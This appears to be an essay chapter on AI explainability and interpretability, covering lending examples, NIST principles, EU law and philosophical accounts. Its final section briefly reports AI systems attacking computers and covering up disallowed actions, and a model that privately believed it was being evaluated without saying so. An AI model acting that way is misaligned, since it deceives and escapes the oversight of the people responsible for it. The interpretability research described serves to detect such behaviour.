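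One reply is that an explanation must be *relevant*. Most of the steps in a full record made no difference to the outcome, so the record contains the reasons for the outcome without identifying them. Finding the steps that matter can be slow. If a network takes a billion steps, testing each one by changing it and rerunning the program would take about 32 years at one second per run, and testing pairs of steps would take far longer.

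We can answer some questions, though, without looking at the steps. If the network uses 20 facts about each applicant, changing each one and rerunning the program takes under a minute and may reveal a reason for the refusal. Many opaque systems therefore still meet the requirement of relevance in this respect, as they should, because this question about them is easy to answer. It is much harder to explain why the network gives so much weight to missed payments. It is also harder to explain a decision about a photograph, where changing a single pixel seldom makes any difference.

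A second answer is that an explanation needs an audience. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* describes a navigation system that sends a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction, because it has received a radio message about an accident on the stretch in between. An engineer could find the accident in the message log, but an ordinary driver couldn't, so the log doesn't explain the detour to her. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident would.

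This reply works only if someone other than the developer chooses the audience, because otherwise a company could name its own engineers as the target group and call the log an explanation. Bersani and colleagues let the recipients set the standard. In one version, the nurse rates a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, and the system meets the requirement if the average is at least 4. But people also give plausible falsehoods good ratings, so someone must check that an explanation is true before its rating can show whether it suits its audience.

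The third reply is to require that people be able to obtain and use an explanation within a certain time and budget. Similarly, we don't call a car repairable if the repair would take 32 years, even if every step is possible. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* mentions limits such as a deadline for systems that work in real time and a ban on leaking confidential information. The right limit depends on the stakes. A week of expert work may be reasonable after a plane crash but not for every refused loan.

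If a system counts as explainable only when people can explain it with limited resources, then inventing a better tool can make a system explainable without changing the system. A disease becomes curable in the same way when someone discovers a drug for it.

No single reply is enough. The definition needs relevance to rule out a short extract from the log, an audience to rule out explaining a refusal with a formula the person can't read, and a limit on time and resources to rule out the 32-year search. Together, the replies suggest that a system is explainable to an audience, with respect to certain outcomes, if someone can find true reasons for those outcomes and put them in a form the audience can understand, using an acceptable amount of time and resources. The lender's formula meets this definition for refusals. A network that another lender rents from a supplier might not, if the supplier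 doesn't let that lender rerun old files.

### What official texts require

An official text can require an organisation to give explanations or to use a system that makes them possible. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accept either. Their principles are:

- *Explanation*: the system "delivers or contains" evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
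- *Meaningful*: the intended recipients can understand the explanations.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanations correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A system that sends reasons with every refusal "delivers" them, while one that stores them where people can look them up "contains" them. The first principle sets no standard of quality, so the bank's misleading letter about the applicant's address satisfies it. If she understands the letter, it also satisfies the second, and only the third rules it out. The fourth would require a program that identifies birds to recognise that it can't classify a picture of an apple, which is not explanation in the usual sense. The principles apply only to systems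 that someone intends or requires to be explainable, and NIST does not say which those are.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions that organisations make using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, the right also covers decisions in which a person has the final say.

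It is unclear whether the right has any effect yet. Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, kept the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026. But an amending regulation that came into force a few days before that date postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the rules that classify the systems Article 86 covers as high-risk. For these systems, the new date is 2 December 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026). A refused applicant could argue that she already has the right, and the lender could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

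The Act also contains requirements for the systems themselves. According to Sovrano and colleagues, the 2021 proposal required developers to design high-risk systems so that users could interpret the output, and to document the general logic of the algorithms so that others could check compliance. These provisions require systems to be explainable whether or not anyone requests an explanation. The corresponding design requirements in the final Act have been postponed, so for now an organisation may owe people explanations under Article 86 before its supplier has to provide a system that makes them possible.

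The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is older and already applies. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that it does. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims this information is a trade secret must give it to a court or authority, which weighs the competing interests.

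The court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even an accurate, full record of a program's steps therefore fails this test. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed if her data had been different. The ruling requires an explanation rather than an explainable system, but a company can't give this kind of explanation unless someone can find out what its system would have done with different data.

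## How does explainability differ from interpretability?

A company can find out what its system would have done with different data without understanding how the system works. Explainability therefore seems to differ from interpretability, but researchers use the two words in conflicting ways. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) lists six works that equate them and eight that distinguish them, and the eight disagree on what the distinction is.

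### Four uses of the two words

Many researchers, including Miller, treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, but add that other people use the words for two separate research programmes.

Some researchers use "interpretability" as the broader term. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) describes it as the problem of understanding the properties of machine-learning models, and treats the questions and methods of XAI as one part of that problem.

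Others use interpretability for understanding what happens inside a model, and explainability for accounts of its outputs. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language-processing systems, ten in industry and five at universities. Ten said that interpretability means understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, and ten said that explainability means explaining a model's output, in one interviewee's words "regardless of the model's inner workings and process". But seven said that the words are interchangeable, so at least two of those seven must also have linked interpretability to the model's inner workings. The interviews are evidence that usage is mixed, but not of how common each use is in the field, because only 14 of the 94 experts the researchers first contacted were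 interested in taking part.

Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, uses the words almost the other way round. For him, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, and an interpretation says what the output means in context. Most of the interviewees would therefore say that a list of a network's weights helps with interpretability, while Broniatowski would say it helps with explanation.

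| Use | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | The same as explainability | The same as interpretability |
| Interpretability as the broader term | Understanding any property of a model | One part of interpretability |
| Interpretability as a grasp of the insides | Understanding how the model works | Being able to say why it gave an output |
| Broniatowski's use | Seeing what an output means for a decision | Being able to describe the mechanism behind it |

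Neither term has a single correct definition. We use *interpretability* for how easily a person can understand a system's own workings, and *explainability* for the system's ability to support explanations of its outcomes. We chose these definitions because they are close to what most of the interviewees said, and because a system can have either property without the other.

### Mechanism and meaning

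Broniatowski bases his distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of how people remember and use information. According to this theory, people form several mental representations of the same information at once, including a *verbatim* representation, which keeps the exact details, and a *gist*, which keeps only the essential meaning. People prefer to make decisions using the least precise representation that still distinguishes their options. Someone who sees a detailed weather forecast may remember only that there is essentially no chance of rain, which is enough to decide whether to go to the beach.

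Extracting the gist takes background knowledge. In one of Broniatowski's examples, programs classify online accounts as malicious or harmless. One program is right 52.4 per cent of the time and another 26.7 per cent. A novice would prefer the first. An expert who knows that the two kinds of account are equally common would see that the first is hardly better than tossing a coin, and that reversing the second program's answers would make it right 73.3 per cent of the time.

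In Broniatowski's view, an interpretable system gives people the gist, and an explainable one gives the detail that engineers need to find and fix faults. If a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

His main example is a program that recommends rejecting an applicant for a rental home. The explanation is that the program uses logistic regression, a formula that converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. It includes the weights and the calculation from the applicant's data, which puts her probability of success below the threshold. The interpretation is that she is a risk because she has no rental history, from which she learns that she needs to establish one. An analyst might work out from the formula that rental history mattered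 most, but the explanation would not necessarily include this.

The rental example doesn't separate the two ideas as well as the engine light does. "Take the car to a mechanic" is not a reason why the light came on, whereas the missing rental history may well be a reason why the program rejected the applicant. Broniatowski says that a person asked to explain the rejection might mention the missing history. The example therefore contrasts a long explanation with a short one.

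Broniatowski's medical example has a different problem. A program estimates a 5 to 10 per cent chance of bacterial illness from a patient's symptoms, and advises against antibiotics. His interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, might have unpleasant side effects and could harm other people by promoting resistance. These points justify the advice, but the program works only from symptoms such as fever and a cough, so the side effects are a reason for its output only if whoever set the threshold had them in mind.

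An interpretation that relies on background knowledge can give a sensible reason that played no part in the output. A landlord who knows that rental histories matter might assume that a program rejected an applicant because of their rental history, when it relied on their postcode. Broniatowski is right that people need to know what an output means for them, and that how much detail they want depends on their skills and personality. But a system could be interpretable in his sense even if nobody understood how it worked.

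### Interpretation as a second explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, define interpretation as something we do to an explanation to make it easier to understand. They reject the common view that AI systems become less explainable as they become more accurate and complicated, arguing that adding complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable.

They argue for this using four philosophical accounts of explanation, including Hempel's. Suppose that laws *L* and facts *E* together entail an outcome *x*, and that we replace *L* with a longer list of more detailed laws that entail it:

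if *L* and *E* entail *x*, and *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ entail *L*, then *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ and *E* entail *x*

The new argument may be much harder to follow, but it is still a deduction from laws and therefore an explanation in Hempel's sense. Similarly, a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a neural network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. Its developers trained the 18-layer network on 41,479 images. It agreed with expert assessments 77 per cent of the time in testing and 90 per cent in a clinic. To explain one classification in Hempel's way, we would list the numbers that represent the image, all the network's weights and connections, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The classification follows from this list, although nobody could grasp the whole list. They conclude that accuracy can conflict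 with understanding but not with explainability. Being able to explain something is necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient.

If the difficulty is that people can't understand an explanation, the solution is to turn it into one that they can. Erasmus and colleagues call this process interpretation, and interpretability is the ability to provide it. They classify interpretations in three ways:

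- A *total* interpretation changes every part of the explanation, including the description of what it explains. For example, it might replace an unfamiliar variable *v* with "radiologically white tissue" throughout. A *partial* interpretation changes only some parts, as when someone finds a shorter proof of the same result from the same premises.
- A *local* interpretation explains only some of the outcomes that the original explanation covered, while a *global* one does not narrow the range in this way.
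- An *approximative* interpretation uses a model with similar outputs, while an *isomorphic* one uses an equivalent model in a more familiar form.

The lender's formula illustrates some of these. The lender approves anyone for whom 2 × income − 3 × missed payments is at least 5, with income in tens of thousands. One local interpretation is that, among people who earn 40,000, the lender approves those who have missed at most one payment. This is exactly right for everyone it covers. An isomorphic interpretation restates the whole rule without changing any decision, for example by saying that an applicant needs an income of at least 25,000 plus 15,000 for each missed payment. Many applicants would find this easier than the formula. "The lender refuses anyone who has missed two payments" is only an approximation, since it is wrong about someone who has missed two but earns 60,000.

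An equivalent model is not always easier to understand, just as someone who understands an English sentence may not understand its translation. Decision trees, which ask a series of simple questions, can approximate a neural network as closely as we like. But Erasmus and colleagues note that trees that approximate useful networks tend to be very large, and that shrinking them makes them less accurate. Interpreting the network therefore again involves a trade-off between accuracy and understanding.

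Their account correctly separates whether an outcome has an explanation from whether anyone can follow it, but it counts a great deal as explanation. They accept that an explanation of why salt dissolves, on Hempel's model, is still an explanation after someone adds the irrelevant premise that the salt was hexed, and say only that it is a worse one. If an explanation is a reason for an outcome, the hexing explains nothing, and most of the weights on the long list may explain nothing either. Finding the weights that matter may take far longer in a complex network than in a simple model, so complexity can make a system less explainable in practice.

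Erasmus and colleagues suggest measuring how well one model approximates another by how closely their outputs agree, for instance by the squared difference between them. But two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Interpreting a model by approximation may therefore replace a true explanation that nobody understands with a clear but false one, unless someone also checks that the new explanation still cites what the original model's output depended on.

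### An opaque model with explainable refusals

The neural network described earlier uses 20 facts about each applicant. Nobody understands how it works, but the lender keeps every file, so an employee can change one fact at a time and rerun the network. The network approves the applicant if she has one missed payment instead of two, but still refuses her if she has lived longer at her address. Trying every pair of changes as well takes another 190 runs, or just over three minutes at one second each. The network always gives the same result for the same file, so a colleague who repeats the test will get the same answer.

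This network is not interpretable, but many of its refusals are explainable from its inputs and outputs alone. Räz, who classifies explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it, calls explanations of this kind black-box explanations. A refused applicant usually wants to know why they were refused, not how the network works.

However, Räz also warns against concluding that the network's insides are irrelevant to her. She may not want them explained, but the best explanation of her refusal may have to draw on them. Suppose three facts in her file are each enough for a refusal. Changing one or two of them will not reverse the decision, so the employee's test will find nothing, but someone who could read the network might find all three.

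### A readable rule with unexplainable refusals

The lender's formula is about as easy to understand as a model can be, but it can't replace a missing file. Suppose that a clerk types in an applicant's income and missed payments, and the program saves only its decision, a refusal. The formula then shows only that her score was below 5. Her file could have been any of these:

| Income | Missed payments | Score |
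|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| 40,000 | 2 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| 60,000 | 3 | 12 − 9 = 3 |

Missed payments had nothing to do with the refusal in the first case, but in the third, the applicant would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. She may remember her own income and missed payments, but she can't tell from them what the clerk typed. So nobody can explain this refusal, even though the formula is still interpretable.

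The remedy is better record-keeping rather than a simpler rule. Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022), in *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, list record-keeping and traceability alongside interpretability and explainability as separate ways of making AI transparent. They criticise the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act for treating records and documentation separately from transparency, which the draft defined partly as enabling users to interpret a system's output. The missing file supports their criticism, because being able to read the rule helps little without the record.

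A readable rule can also depend on an unreadable input. Suppose another lender replaces missed payments in the formula with a risk grade that it buys from a credit agency, which calculates the grade with a neural network. An applicant who earns 40,000 and has a grade of 2 scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the lender refuses her. Her grade is a true reason for the refusal, and anyone can see how it led to the decision. But she will probably ask why her grade is 2, and the lender can't answer unless the agency reruns its network with altered data. The lender could truthfully advertise a simple, readable rule even though the agency's network determines every difference in score between applicants with the same income.

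According to *GFGE*, some researchers think interpretable models can explain their outputs by default, and others think explainable models are interpretable by default. The lender's network is a counterexample to the view that whatever is explainable is interpretable. The formula without records shows that an interpretable model is not enough to make decisions explainable, although someone with both the formula and the file can explain any refusal. Interpretability is therefore one way to make a system explainable, and often the easiest, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

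### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models used for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. In a definition that Broniatowski quotes, she says explainable machine learning means creating a second model to explain an opaque one. According to Graziani and colleagues, she objects that such explanations are not faithful to what the original model computes and often give too little detail to show what it is doing.

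Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that either the second model is unfaithful to the first or nobody knows how faithful it is. If it were completely faithful, the first model would no longer be a black box and would not need explaining.

This is a serious problem for surrogates such as those LIME produces. A surrogate that agrees with a lender's network about 95 of 100 applicants is wrong about the other five, and may also give the wrong reasons for the 95 decisions it gets right.

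But some post hoc explanations don't use a second model. The employee who changes an applicant's file reruns the original network, and so sees exactly what it does with the altered file. The employee can make a mistake only by generalising from the cases tested to untested ones.

The dilemma also assumes that a faithful account has to cover the whole model. Suppose the employee tries every number of missed payments from 0 to 10, leaves the rest of the file unchanged and finds that the network refuses the applicant at two or more. The result is accurate for all 11 cases, yet the network is still a black box. If someone did find a readable account that was faithful in every case, Erasmus and colleagues would call it a successful interpretation, because the aim of interpretation is to make the network no longer opaque.

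Rudin's practical advice is sound when an interpretable model is just as accurate, because the lender then loses nothing by using it. She thinks this happens more often than people assume. But Dhaini and colleagues report that the people they interviewed often saw performance fall when they used models designed to be explainable. Readable models also don't guarantee better judgment. Broniatowski cites an experiment in which seeing a model that used only a few features did not help people make more accurate predictions. It may also have made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes, because they had too much information to deal with.

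A model can also combine the two approaches. Rudin's definition of an interpretable model includes models that obey known constraints, such as *monotonicity*, meaning that an input can push the output in only one direction. A developer could design a neural network so that missing another payment never improves anyone's chances. If it refused someone with two missed payments, we would know without running it again that it would also refuse her with three or more. The constraint would make the network's decisions easier to explain, even if it still had millions of weights that nobody could read.

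### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers who study large language models have recently changed which of these properties they pursue. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by dividing the networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks.

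Anthropic's team originally sought a complete account of a model's mechanisms. This counts as interpretability in the sense used here, because it would let people understand the model whether or not they had a particular output to explain. The team has found such an account hard to achieve but is making progress in translating a model's internal activity into text.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do this. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The method uses two copies of the model:

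1. One copy, *V*, turns an activation *h* into a written description.
2. The other copy, *R*, tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone.
3. Training adjusts both copies so that *R*(*V*(*h*)) is as close as possible to *h*.

The description has to carry information about the activation, or the second copy could not reconstruct it. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, so the two copies might come to use some words in their own way, or a description might include false details that do not affect the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

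Such a translation serves interpretability because it makes one of the model's internal states readable, but it does not yet explain an output. If the text shows that a model suspected a test before it refused a request, the suspicion may not have caused the refusal. Researchers could check by suppressing the suspicion and seeing whether the model still refuses. Others ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California to see whether its answer changed.

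The purposes Lindsey gives for the new work mostly concern explainability. AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what the systems were "thinking" when they acted and what led them to do it. These questions are about particular outcomes, and investigators can answer them without a complete account of the network. Written reasoning may become less useful for answering them. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team does not yet consider its translation tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

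Complete interpretability may still be achievable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to think networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis and thinks people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, networks are much more interpretable than they seemed, but explaining a particular answer would still require finding which neurons it depended on.
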